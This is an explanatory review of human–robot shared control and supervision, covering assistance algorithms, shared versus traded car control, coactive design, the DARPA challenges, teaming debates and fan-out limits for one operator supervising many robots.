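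Calculating the best action under uncertainty is usually intractable, so the program uses a shortcut called hindsight optimization, which assumes that the goal will be known for certain after the next move. As a result, the program never makes a move just to test the person's reaction. Such moves would probably annoy the person. The program also estimates the goal only from the person's commands. If it counted the robot's movements as well, it would treat its own help towards the left doorway as further evidence that the person wanted to go there.

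Javdani (2017) points out that a robot can't always learn the goal by asking, because people often choose from a continuous range, such as how big a bite of food to cut, and cannot specify the goal exactly. The 2015 method has a related weakness, because it assumes a fixed list of possible goals. If the list includes the doorways but not a hole in the wall, a firefighter heading for the hole would get help towards the doorways.

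In principle, this approach also avoids the beam if the cost function includes collisions, because driving straight then has a high cost whichever goal she has. The experiment did not test this, because its cost function depended only on the distance to the target.

### Faster help that users liked less

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with Dragan and Srinivasa's blending in a study of ten people, nine men and one woman, all with experience in robotics. Each person steered a robot arm with two joysticks and picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. Half of them used blending first.

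Participants were significantly faster with the new method, gave significantly less input, and recognised that they were faster. Even so, they tended to prefer blending. On a seven-point scale, they rated their willingness to use blending at 4.9 on average, against 4.1 for the new method. When asked to choose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), they averaged 2.9. None of these differences in preference was statistically significant, so the study does not establish that people like blending better, though it does count against assuming that they will like whichever method is faster.

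Participants felt more in control with blending. The difference was smaller when they rated whether the robot had done what they wanted, so for some of them the robot seems to have moved in the right direction even though they didn't feel they had directed it. One participant admitted to being a little faster with the new method but disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own.

The recorded movements help explain the split. Some participants who preferred the new method let the arm move mostly on its own and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often steered against the assistance, even when the program had the right goal, probably because they wanted to reach the object by a different path. Both groups violated the model's assumption that people ignore the assistance when they give commands. A few participants thought they might come to like the new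 method with practice, but each made only three recorded grasps with it.

The result surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that people were willing to give up control to finish sooner. Users had preferred more control in some earlier work, including a 2012 study of people with spinal cord injuries using an assistive robot, but in those cases the methods had taken about the same time. Designers who want to restore the feeling of control could raise the penalty for departing from the person's command, but the robot would then help less.

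### Sharing or trading control of a car

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink developed their article from ten years of debates in front of students. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, and De Winter for traded control, in which the car drives itself and the driver takes over when necessary. Petermeijer then weighs the two cases.

Abbink mainly argues that the familiar problems of supervising automation come from trading control. He says a driver whose hands are on a guided wheel keeps practising and can feel when the automation is performing poorly. He cites a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and others in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with haptic guidance stayed on the road, while all the drivers who had been supervising the automation ran off it. De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and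 that manufacturers can use reports of such failures to remove the causes. Petermeijer finds Abbink's claim plausible but says that there is little evidence for it and that a driver who uses such a system for long periods may stop paying attention even with her hands on the wheel.

Abbink and De Winter also disagree about ordinary driving. Abbink cites a 2012 study by Mulder and others in which drivers with haptic guidance kept to their lane better than drivers without it, and better than the guidance did when nobody held the wheel. He calls the combination greater than the sum of its parts, which overstates the result because the experiment did not include an automated system designed to steer alone. De Winter calls the benefits modest. On a narrow road, drivers averaged 8.7 centimetres from the middle of the lane without guidance and 7.4 with it. He says that if the aim is accurate lane-keeping,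 the car can do it better without a person. Abbink replies that the small gains in routine driving are a bonus, and that the real purpose is to keep the driver able to catch errors.

According to de Winter, haptic guidance also has some of the faults that Abbink attributes to trading. In one simulator study, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with guidance and 105.7 km/h without it, which reduced the safety benefit. Reducing the guidance above a set speed prevented this. De Winter also cites research finding that physically guiding people's movements doesn't help them learn those movements and may hinder learning. Abbink, however, expects continuous involvement to preserve skill. Neither has long-term evidence from drivers, so we don't know whether haptic guidance or trading would leave a person better at driving by hand after five years.

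Another dispute concerns conflicts between the driver's steering and the car's. If the car starts to change lanes and the driver wants to stay, they push against each other through the wheel. De Winter cites research in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, a form of traded control, partly because the lane-keeping assistance was uncomfortable. Abbink hopes that the car can learn from the driver's corrections and adapt its path. In Petermeijer's test-track study, the same steering software guided cars closely past a parked vehicle under both traded and shared control. Drivers under traded control switched the automation off by taking over, while those under shared control had to push against the wheel. Both could be annoying, but the drivers preferred shared control.

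De Winter draws on a 2020 simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. He uses its results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%.

| Arrangement | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Automation steers alone | 10 |
| Strong haptic guidance | 55 |
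| Weak haptic guidance | 228 |

With shared control, some drivers steered badly and hit the pedestrian even when the guidance was correct. De Winter says automation would still lead to fewer crashes if it were right only 75% of the time. Abbink excludes emergency systems from the debate because they act only in specific situations that are too fast for people, and de Winter accuses him of changing the terms of the argument. De Winter is right that briefly taking over the steering counts as trading control. The result supports letting the car act alone in an emergency, but it does not support relying on a driver to rescue the car, because the automation in that experiment had disconnected the steering wheel and so the experiment did not test whether an inattentive driver can take control back.

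De Winter also points to the more than a million road deaths a year, which he blames mainly on human error. Petermeijer objects that the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so almost any crash in which the car worked as designed will count as the driver's error in the statistics.

Petermeijer proposes that the choice between shared and traded control should depend on how complex the surroundings are. On a motorway, where the car can predict most problems and give the driver plenty of notice, traded control should work best. In moderately complex traffic, the automation will make errors that leave no time for a handover, so the driver should share control and correct them as they occur. In a crowded city centre, even shared control may have to be switched off. The three researchers present this as a hypothesis. It is a sensible one, but few experiments have compared sharing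 and trading directly, and most of the evidence comes from simulators. Abbink accepts traded control once manufacturers are willing to take responsibility for what the car does.

The proposal does not apply directly to the rescue robot. A burning building is complex, but the robot can usually stop and wait, so a handover is less dangerous than in a moving car. A stronger reason for the firefighter to share control is that precise driving is hard with a joystick and a narrow, delayed camera view.

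### Assistance and the sense of control

People who use assistive robots because they cannot move their own arms may care about control for its own sake. Researchers measure sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* summarises a 2025 experiment by Collier, Narayan and Admoni, who found that more robotic assistance reliably improved success and efficiency but reduced users' sense of control.

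The brain–robot study tested 30 healthy adults in 15 pairs. Each pair had ten minutes to get two robots in a simulated kitchen to serve the right food and drink to both people. Every pair used three levels of autonomy once each, in random order. At the lowest level, participants steered the robots and commanded each action; at the middle level, they sent the robots to landmarks and chose what to do there; and at the highest, they only picked a meal and a drink. Participants made choices with their brain signals by imagining a movement.

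| Result | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pairs that ran out of time | 10 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Average completion time (seconds) | 483 | 425 | 151 |
| Average time spent giving commands (seconds) | 250 | 143 | 17 |

Both higher levels were significantly more successful than assisted teleoperation. The difference between those two levels, 12 successes against 10, was not significant, and the input devices could explain it. The program that interpreted the brain signals was right only 59% of the time when choosing between two options, little better than chance. Under full automation, participants chose the food and drink with those signals alone, so an error could make the robot fetch the wrong item. At the middle level, they selected the object with their eyes first, which limited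 the effect of such errors. The researchers acknowledge that eye tracking might have changed the result for full automation.

Participants found full automation the least tiring and easiest to use, and generally preferred it. Their sense of agency tended to be higher at the middle level than under full automation, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Letting the robots drive between landmarks did not measurably reduce their sense of agency. This fits the blending experiment by Mol and colleagues, in which people felt in charge as long as they chose where the tool went. Under the narrow definition, the middle level isn't shared control, because the person and the robot never steer at the same moment.

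Healthy volunteers who use a robot for one session lose little by letting it choose the route to the pasta. The researchers suggest that people with severe impairments might value control more, but they did not test any. Some volunteers who liked full automation still wanted more feedback and a way to intervene when necessary.

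## Designing for people and robots that depend on each other

Some of those volunteers missed having feedback and a way to intervene, which a designer can easily leave out by deciding only who steers. In coactive design, a method that starts from such needs, designers first ask how the person and the robot will depend on each other, then decide who does what.

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues drew on years of their own work on adjustable autonomy. They had found it hard to know what to adjust and when, because changing one part of the job affects the rest in ways that are hard to predict. In their view, allocating tasks leaves out the coordination between the parties, even when the allocation can change during the job.

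### What each party needs from the other

Johnson and colleagues define capacity as everything a person or robot needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources. A robot that can open doors but doesn't have enough battery to reach one lacks the capacity to do the job alone, so it is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships that the parties use to manage such gaps when they work together.

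These relationships create new needs. With a guide dog, a blind person can find a way around obstacles but has to control where the dog leads. Similarly, the rescue robot lets the firefighter see inside the building, but she has to tell it where to look and keep it within radio range.

Some dependencies are hard, meaning that the job fails unless somebody meets them, as when a load is too heavy for the robot alone. Others are soft, meaning that they are opportunities to do the job better, such as warning a partner about a step or mentioning that you are running late. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies, but they did not measure this.

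To support either kind, a designer has to meet three requirements:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's condition and of what it knows about the task and surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on them when planning.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, through orders, suggestions or warnings.

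All three apply in both directions. The robot should be able to warn the firefighter that she is about to drive it into a hole, and it should take account of what she is likely to do next. The designer needs only enough of each to support the chosen relationships. More can be worse, since a firefighter with forty readings on her screen may miss the one that matters.

### An interdependence table for a blocked doorway

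Johnson and colleagues turn these requirements into an interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the job into steps, lists the capacities each step needs, and considers every arrangement in which one party performs the step and the others support it. The designer then records the assessment in colours, whose meaning depends on the column.

| Colour | For the party doing the step | For the party helping |
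|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Help could save time or effort |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Help would make success more likely |
| Orange | Can do part of it, but not enough | The step needs this help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Suppose a metal shelf has fallen across a doorway, the rescue robot has an arm that could drag it away, and the firefighter already has a camera picture. The assessments in the table below are invented.

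| Step | Robot does it | Firefighter helps | Firefighter does it by remote control | Robot helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the obstacle | Yellow: smoke confuses its detector | Yellow: she checks the picture | Yellow: she has a narrow view | Yellow: it adds a thermal picture |
| Judge whether the shelf is holding up the ceiling | Orange: it can measure the tilt but not judge the load | Orange: she has to decide | Yellow: she may misjudge a picture | Yellow: it measures the tilt |
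| Grip the shelf | Yellow: the gripper can slip | Yellow: she corrects its position | Yellow: the arm is awkward to steer | Yellow: it shows what the arm can reach |
| Correct the tracks as the shelf slides | Green | Red: the radio delay is too long | Red: the radio delay is too long | – |
| Choose where to leave the shelf | Green | Green: she knows which way the crew will come | Green | Green: it finds the nearest clear floor |

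The second row leads to three requirements. The firefighter can't judge the load unless she sees what the shelf is touching, so the robot has to show her the top of the doorway (observability). It must always stop before pulling, so that she can count on being asked (predictability). Her answer must determine whether it pulls (directability). A button that stops the robot once it has started pulling would meet none of these requirements, because the ceiling may already be coming down.

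The colours also show what the robot should do if the radio link fails. It can still identify and grip the shelf, though less reliably, but it cannot safely decide to pull, so it should leave the shelf alone. This improves on a rule that treats all questions alike. In Terrence Fong's 2001 collaborative control system, on which Johnson and colleagues build, the robot sent the person a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, it decided for itself. That is reasonable for a yellow step, where the robot can usually manage, but dangerous for an orange one.

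The fourth row shows that nobody can rescue the robot if its track control fails, so the engineers should put much of their effort into making that part dependable. The last row contains only soft dependencies, which a designer short of time could skip without stopping the job.

The colours can hide the method's limits. Yellow covers both a robot that succeeds 99% of the time and one that succeeds 60%, although the firefighter should probably treat them very differently. The table also leaves out what is lost by waiting for help, so a designer still needs something like the transfer-of-control calculation. And the entries are the designers' own judgements. If they wrongly believe that the detector never mistakes a person for a blanket, they will colour that cell green and may never build the display that would have let the firefighter catch it.

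### The method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

In 2013, Johnson and colleagues, part of a team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), used coactive design for the first phase of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest to develop robots that could help after disasters. The teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas. It had to walk over mud, hills and debris, connect a hose to a tap and turn a valve, and get into a vehicle, drive it and get out. Each team attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes per attempt.

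DARPA delayed communications by at least half a second and limited how much data the teams could send, to encourage them to make the robot more autonomous. The IHMC team accepted these limits so that the operator could take part. It left recognising the hose to the operator, who could do it easily and more reliably than a program. The operator dragged a virtual hose over the real one in a three-dimensional model to show the robot where the hose was. If the robot's position estimate drifted, the operator could see the virtual hose move out of line with the sensor data and drag it back to correct the error.

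The team learned most from a failed attempt to automate the grasp by recording a successful one and replaying the sequence. The robot could not check its own grip, and the replay ran without interruption, so the operator had no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team made the program show each step before carrying it out, but an error still meant stopping and rewriting the sequence. The team was satisfied only once the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

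In the five hose runs, the team used 50 of these sequences and let half of them run without intervention. The operator paused about nine times per run to check progress and made about seven corrections. Eight sequences still failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

Removing a control because people seldom use it can be a mistake. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging virtual copies of the arms into position. The other 1% required control of individual joints, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs.

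IHMC came first among the 26 teams that qualified, with 52 of a possible 60 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, but Johnson and colleagues credit IHMC's win to the team's ability to recover when something went wrong. For example, when the car left the road and the automatic method of engaging reverse failed, the operator saw why and engaged it another way.

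The contest was demanding, and the organisers withheld the details of each task beforehand, but it was not a controlled test of the method. The teams also differed in their software, money and operators, and IHMC did not build a second system without the interdependence table for comparison. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same displays without the table. The records of the runs are better evidence. They show that the operator intervened often and that the team recovered when automation failed. This supports giving people several ways to intervene, whether or not a designer uses the table to find them.

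The first phase also took place entirely in simulation. The later phases used physical robots, and Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) report in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the team finished first or second in all three phases, so its success was not limited to simulation. However, a team of engineers supported the operator, and a firefighter with two days of training might accomplish much less with the same interface.

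### Teams with a machine member

Researchers use the term human–autonomy team for people and autonomous machines with interdependent roles and a common goal. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) requires such a team to have at least one person and one autonomous agent. In the military teams it describes, people take responsibility for the mission and the high-level decisions, while the machines process data and perform assigned tasks. An engineer could call much of this supervisory control, but in a team the machine also shares information and recommendations before the person decides, so communication runs both ways.

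A machine's value as a team member depends partly on which person it replaces. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), Nathan McNeese and colleagues compared three-member teams running a simulated uncrewed aircraft. The pilot was a computer program in ten teams, an inexperienced person in ten and an experienced member of the research staff in the other ten. Teams with the program did about as well on the overall mission as those with a novice but processed targets less efficiently. Teams with an experienced pilot generally did better than both.

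Ten teams of each kind are too few to show that the program and the novices were equally good. The program also predates large language models, which could make a machine teammate much easier to talk to. But the comparison with the experienced pilots is still a useful warning, because a fire service would lose more by replacing an experienced crew member than by replacing a recruit. Designers also can't assume that adding a machine to a team improves it, given the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others.

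For a more recent paper, *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, Retzer and Niessen (2026) interviewed 20 workers in hospitality, prototype manufacturing and care about what they want from such machines. The workers had specific preferences, and Retzer and Niessen conclude that designers should adjust a robot's autonomy carefully to its task and setting. They note that more autonomy can make a robot more helpful by reducing the input it needs, but also more threatening to people's jobs and safety. The interviews didn't test how teams perform, and 20 people can't represent three industries, but the findings give designers a reason to consult workers before deciding to add a robot to their team.

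### The case for tools

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has long worked on user interfaces, rejects the idea of machine teammates. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he names Johnson and colleagues as an example of what he opposes and writes, "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He wants designers to build powerful tools that people direct and remain responsible for.

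He thinks designers have accepted a false trade-off between automation and human control, because the older scales place the two at opposite ends of a single line. He admits his own textbook did the same. He proposes putting them on two separate axes, which gives four combinations.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Shneiderman's usual goal for complex, poorly understood tasks |
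| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

A surgical robot combines high automation with high human control, and the surgeon can make more precise cuts with it than by hand. Shneiderman doesn't recommend this combination for everything. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and a pianist may want no automated help.

He also warns against too much automation or too much human control. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control system involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it, and the pilots had no training in overriding it. But people with unlimited control can also make deadly mistakes, so aircraft have a lock that prevents pilots from using reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor detects that the plane is on the ground.

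Shneiderman gives two main reasons for dropping the word "teammate". He thinks designers who model a machine on a human colleague will neglect what computers do unusually well, such as sensing, fast calculation and displaying large amounts of information. He also wants responsibility to be clear. If the rescue robot misses a child, a report that "the team" missed her could obscure who chose the detector, who tested it and who decided to rely on it. He would use records of what the system did, open reporting of failures and independent oversight to support that responsibility.

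He is right that a whole system can have plenty of both automation and human control, but the claim is harder to apply to a single decision. If the robot decides whether to pull the shelf, the firefighter does not, even if automation and control are measured on separate axes. She can have high control alongside high automation because she makes that decision and the robot grips and pulls. The two axes show that automation need not reduce control, but they do not identify the decisions she has to keep. With an interdependence table, the designer at least has to go through those decisions one by one.

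### What the teaming researchers can answer

Johnson and colleagues wrote six years before Shneiderman, but their method already answers much of his argument. They say that designers should consider what each party needs from the other in the same way, but they do not mean that a "teammate" is an equal, since the parties' abilities may differ greatly. During the hose task, their operator could inspect the next step, change it or skip it. This is close to what Shneiderman asks of a tool, and IHMC's system would fit comfortably in his top right corner.

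They can also object that the word "tool" leaves out a design problem. A hammer does nothing until somebody swings it, but the rescue robot may set off down a corridor while the firefighter is talking to her crew. She needs to be able to predict what it will do next, and it should have some way of detecting whether she has noticed the hole in the floor. A designer who thinks only of tools may give her good controls but overlook the information the robot needs about her.

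The two sides share some criticisms of autonomy. Shneiderman quotes with approval a 2013 article on the damaging "myths of autonomy" by Jeffrey Bradshaw and others, and Bradshaw is the second author of *Coactive Design*. Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "autonomy". They still disagree about how much initiative a machine should take. Johnson and colleagues want a machine to be able to direct people as well as follow them, at least through suggestions and warnings, and would let it make some decisions on a person's behalf. Shneiderman accepts automatic limits on people, like the lock on reverse thrust, but treats them as safeguards that human designers have built.

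For the firefighter, it seems most practical to combine the teaming researchers' engineering with Shneiderman's language. She needs a robot that reports its plans and warns her of danger. Calling it a teammate adds nothing to those functions and may lead her to expect it to look out for her in situations its designers never considered.

### Autonomy as an effect of the arrangement

Shneiderman, like the teaming researchers, mostly discusses the person, the machine and how they interact. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Jutta Weber also consider the decisions that lead to automation. In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), they argue that the growing automation of military systems results from what people do, including where they invest, so it is not inevitable and people can change it.

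In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for international talks on weapons, Suchman (2016) describes autonomy as "a capacity enabled by particular configurations of people and technologies" and denies that it belongs to an individual person or machine. Different configurations make different actions possible, so she would ask whether each one leaves people able to take responsibility for what happens.

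The same rescue robot can leave firefighters with very different amounts of control. One fire service might give the firefighter supervising it a building plan, weekly practice and a second crew member to handle the radio. Another might buy the robot to save on staff, so its firefighter has to supervise the robot while directing the crew. Both robots have the same software and stop button, but only the first firefighter has much chance of noticing when she should press the button. Uber made a similar change when it removed the second operator from its test cars, which reduced human control without changing the driving system's abilities.

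If control depends on the whole arrangement, an engineer has to look for it in design, deployment and use. Suchman argues that a military order leaves room for judgement because nobody can specify every situation in advance, so the soldier has to work out how the order applies. A machine, she argues, needs its designers to specify the conditions under which it should act. People therefore make some of the decisions behind a machine's actions during design, long before anyone switches it on.

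Her case for looking at deployment and use draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the software plans for American missile defence in the 1980s. Parnas distinguished between a program that meets its specification and one that can detect whether the specification fits the situation. Simulation can test whether a program meets its specification, but only realistic trials or experience in service can establish whether it can detect a poor fit. A rescue robot may pass every test of moving shelves but still pull one that is holding up a ceiling, because no tester anticipated that situation.

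Suchman's technical assessment is ten years old, and newer models can interpret pictures and instructions that no programmer described beforehand. This weakens the claim that designers must spell out every condition unambiguously, though they still choose the training data, the tests and the actions the robot may take. The newer models may even make the gap Parnas identified harder to close, because nobody can check a learned judgement against a complete written rule.

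An engineer could apply this by extending the interdependence table. Johnson and colleagues allow its columns to represent roles as well as individuals, so the manufacturer, the fire chief and the training officer could each have a column. For the shelf, the engineer would record who decided what the robot may pull, who tested it in smoke, who makes sure the operator has no other duties, and who can withdraw the robot after a near miss. An orange cell in the training officer's column would mean the robot should not enter a building until the training is done.

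It is hard to decide where the arrangement ends. It includes the firm that labelled the training pictures, the council that cut the fire service's budget and the regulator that approved the radio. Suchman's question about responsibility helps to sort them, but an engineer can't use it to work out how much each one matters or how good an arrangement has to be. Asking it could also spread responsibility so widely that nobody in particular has to answer for the missed child, which is the outcome that both she and Shneiderman want to prevent.

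Suchman says autonomy is not an individual capacity, but her case against autonomous weapons relies on an ability to judge situations that people have and, in her view, machines lack. She could answer that the ability belongs to the person, while the chance to use it depends on the arrangement. That answer is plausible and fits the two fire services, where equally skilled firefighters have unequal control. But it means an engineer still has to examine what the person and the machine can each do, as well as the arrangement.

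## One person supervising many robots

A well-trained firefighter who supervises one robot and has no other duties has a good chance of noticing when it goes wrong. If the fire service gives her four more robots, her skill and authority stay the same, but each robot gets, on average, at most a fifth of her attention. She can still stop any of them, but only if she is watching it when it goes wrong.

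Employers have a strong reason to increase the number of robots each person supervises. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, the computer scientist Julie Adams says that using delivery drones on a large scale makes business sense but will require one person to be responsible for many of them. Researchers have tried to calculate how many robots one person can handle.

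### Neglect time and fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. It is calculated from neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably while nobody attends to it, and interaction time, which is how long one intervention takes, including working out what is wrong.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), derive fan-out from the share of a person's time that each robot takes up. Suppose the rescue robot can search for 60 seconds by itself and then needs 15 seconds of the firefighter's help. It takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of her time, so she can operate five such robots. The usual form of the formula gives the same answer:

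FO = NT / IT + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5

Fan-out (FO) is neglect time (NT) divided by interaction time (IT), plus 1. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain that the 1 counts the first robot. If a firefighter has time to help four other robots while the first runs by itself, the firefighter can supervise five in total.

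Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If the fire chief wants a faster search and the firefighter has to redirect each robot after 30 seconds, fan-out falls to 3, although the robots are the same. A designer can also lengthen neglect time without helping anyone. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can ignore a slower robot for longer because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot also arrives later.

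The formula assumes identical robots. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to help all the others. Suppose the firefighter has four robots that each need 15 seconds of help. Three can run alone for 60 seconds, and the fourth for only 30. Helping the first three takes 45 seconds, so the fourth will have needed help for 15 seconds by the time the firefighter gets to it. With the average neglect time of 52.5 seconds, the formula still gives a fan-out of 4.5, which would be enough for all four robots.

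### Testing the formula in simulated mazes

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze for ten targets. They gave each participant 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and measured fan-out as the average number moving at any moment. The first participants were students who often collected their pay without trying very hard, so Olsen and Wood switched to races between groups of eight, with cash prizes.

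All the robots had the same controls but dealt with obstacles differently. The table gives the average fan-out in three of the competitions.

| Robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, low-resolution display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a path around what it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

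Fan-out depends on the task and the interface as well as the robot. The same planning robot had a fan-out of 9 in an open maze but 4 in a crowded one that participants had to scroll across.

The tests support the formula only indirectly. Interaction time is hard to measure because interaction happens largely in the user's head, so Olsen and Wood calculated it from the other two quantities. They then checked whether it stayed constant for robots with identical controls. It did in the first two competitions, but on the low-resolution display it was noticeably higher for the simplest robot. They also found that users stepped in sooner than necessary, because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to solve a problem. Measuring neglect time on the robot alone will therefore overestimate it.

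The measure itself is a bigger problem for anyone interested in control. A fan-out of 9 means that nine robots were moving, which is a reasonable sign of productivity but not evidence that the user would have noticed if one had started doing something harmful. The simulated robots never crashed or fell into holes, so users had little reason to watch for harmful behavior.

### Adding the time robots spend waiting

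A robot that needs help doesn't always get it at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each rescue robot waits 15 seconds on average before the firefighter starts to help it, fan-out is 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3, so she can supervise three robots instead of five.

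A robot waits either because its operator is busy with another robot, which creates a queue, or because she has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the second kind of wait to a loss of situation awareness, which can come from overload or from boredom and complacency.

In one experiment, twelve people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervised four simulated military drones. They took part in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each person had one of four kinds of decision support, ranging from a table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

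Waits that the operator hadn't noticed averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of support. The reduction was smallest for the system with the veto, whose operators no longer had to arm and fire by hand. They still had to judge those actions and change plans and routes, and they also left drones waiting.

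The worst results came from a system meant to prevent overload. It highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and long queues formed late in the session.

With only three people for each kind of support, the exact percentages are unreliable, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. Everyone also supervised exactly four drones, so the experiment did not test its predictions for other numbers. This is a problem because waiting time depends on the number of robots. If the firefighter gives up two of her five robots, the queue gets shorter, and the 15-second wait that justified giving them up no longer applies. The formula is useful as a warning that the simple version is too optimistic, which is roughly how Cummings and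 Mitchell present it when they call the result an upper limit.

The paper also cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By the simple formula, a firefighter is busy 60% of the time with three robots, 80% with four and 100% with five, so staying under 70% would also mean stopping at three.

### When several robots need help at once

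The simple formula works only if each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Crandall and colleagues also assume that one robot's performance doesn't depend on another's, but in a real building one event can affect all of them.

If smoke fills the floor and all five robots stop together, the firefighter helps the first one immediately, but the others wait 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds. If conditions then return to normal, the robots will need help at different times again and the problem disappears. While the smoke remains, though, each robot may manage only 15 seconds by itself. That would reduce fan-out to 2, but the firefighter has five robots. By the time she has helped the third, the first has stopped again, so she cannot catch up.

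The same event therefore makes the requests coincide and makes each robot need help more often. It may also lengthen each intervention, because the pictures are harder to read. If the robots asked for help, she would not have to notice which ones had stopped, but five requests would still form a queue. An average taken over ordinary days is a poor guide to how many robots she can control when control matters most.

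### Commanding groups instead of individual robots

Fan-out assumes that the operator attends to robots one at a time. In swarm control, she gives an order to a group or for an area, and software assigns the robots their tasks. The firefighter might mark the second floor and order a search, and the robots would divide the rooms among themselves. Her effort would then depend mainly on the number of orders, so adding ten robots to the search might give her almost no extra work.

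In the system that Adams and her colleagues used in a Pentagon research programme, the operator picks a tactic, such as inspecting the outside of a building. She can name the robots, name a group or leave the choice to a program called the dispatcher, which looks for nearby robots with the right equipment. If a drone's battery runs low, another can automatically replace it. The operator can also prepare a mission plan in advance, with phases that begin when she gives a signal.

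Letting the robots do each other's jobs deliberately breaks the assumption that they are independent, and it changes what the operator controls. She decides which building to inspect, but she may not know which drone is inspecting it or why it took that route. Most of the advantage disappears if she needs a particular robot to do a particular task. The operators in the programme found assembling a group by hand tedious and error-prone, and one said that it left them unable to think about anything else.

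### A field test with about a hundred robots

DARPA ran its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme at army training sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and answer the title's question with "Yes!" One person, the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the site and sent small drones and wheeled robots to find and secure a target. Printed tags represented civilians, enemies and explosives.

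Two commanders took turns supervising the robots. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise around them, and a program used these to estimate their workload every five seconds. The program classed 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

The figure is less precise than it looks. The commanders worked in headsets, so much of their workload must have been visual, but they couldn't wear eye trackers as well, and the researchers filled in averages from a model of a different task. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced the missing readings with random values from a plausible range. The program was trained on data from laboratory work in which a person supervised a single simulated aircraft. Adams and colleagues acknowledge these problems and argue that the estimates still rose and fell with the commanders'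 tasks, but that doesn't show that the overload threshold was in the right place.

Both commanders had also helped develop the system and used its interface three to eight hours a week. The result shows that experts can do the job, but a newly trained soldier or firefighter might be overloaded much more often.

The commander often supervised fewer robots than the swarm started with. On 15 November, for example, the swarm had 88 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones before the mission, but tags representing enemies disabled many vehicles before they had gone far, often leaving fewer than a hundred active. Only the commander gave the swarm orders, but other people swapped batteries, watched for safety problems and monitored the dispatcher. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles. Its commander followed the mission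 without directly commanding the swarm, a separate operator turned the plan into tactics, and a "swarm health engineer" looked after the network and individual robots.

Low workload is also poor evidence of control. One commander said that mission plans took little effort because he wasn't "really doing a lot" once they were running. A single wrong signal could have serious consequences. He could issue separate orders, but the interface gave him no real way to change the plan in response to new information. On another occasion, a network problem left the robots' reported positions at least half a minute out of date. The team kept assigning tasks, and he described it as "flying blind". A workload monitor might detect the strain of such a moment, but it doesn't measure whether the commander's orders still make sense.

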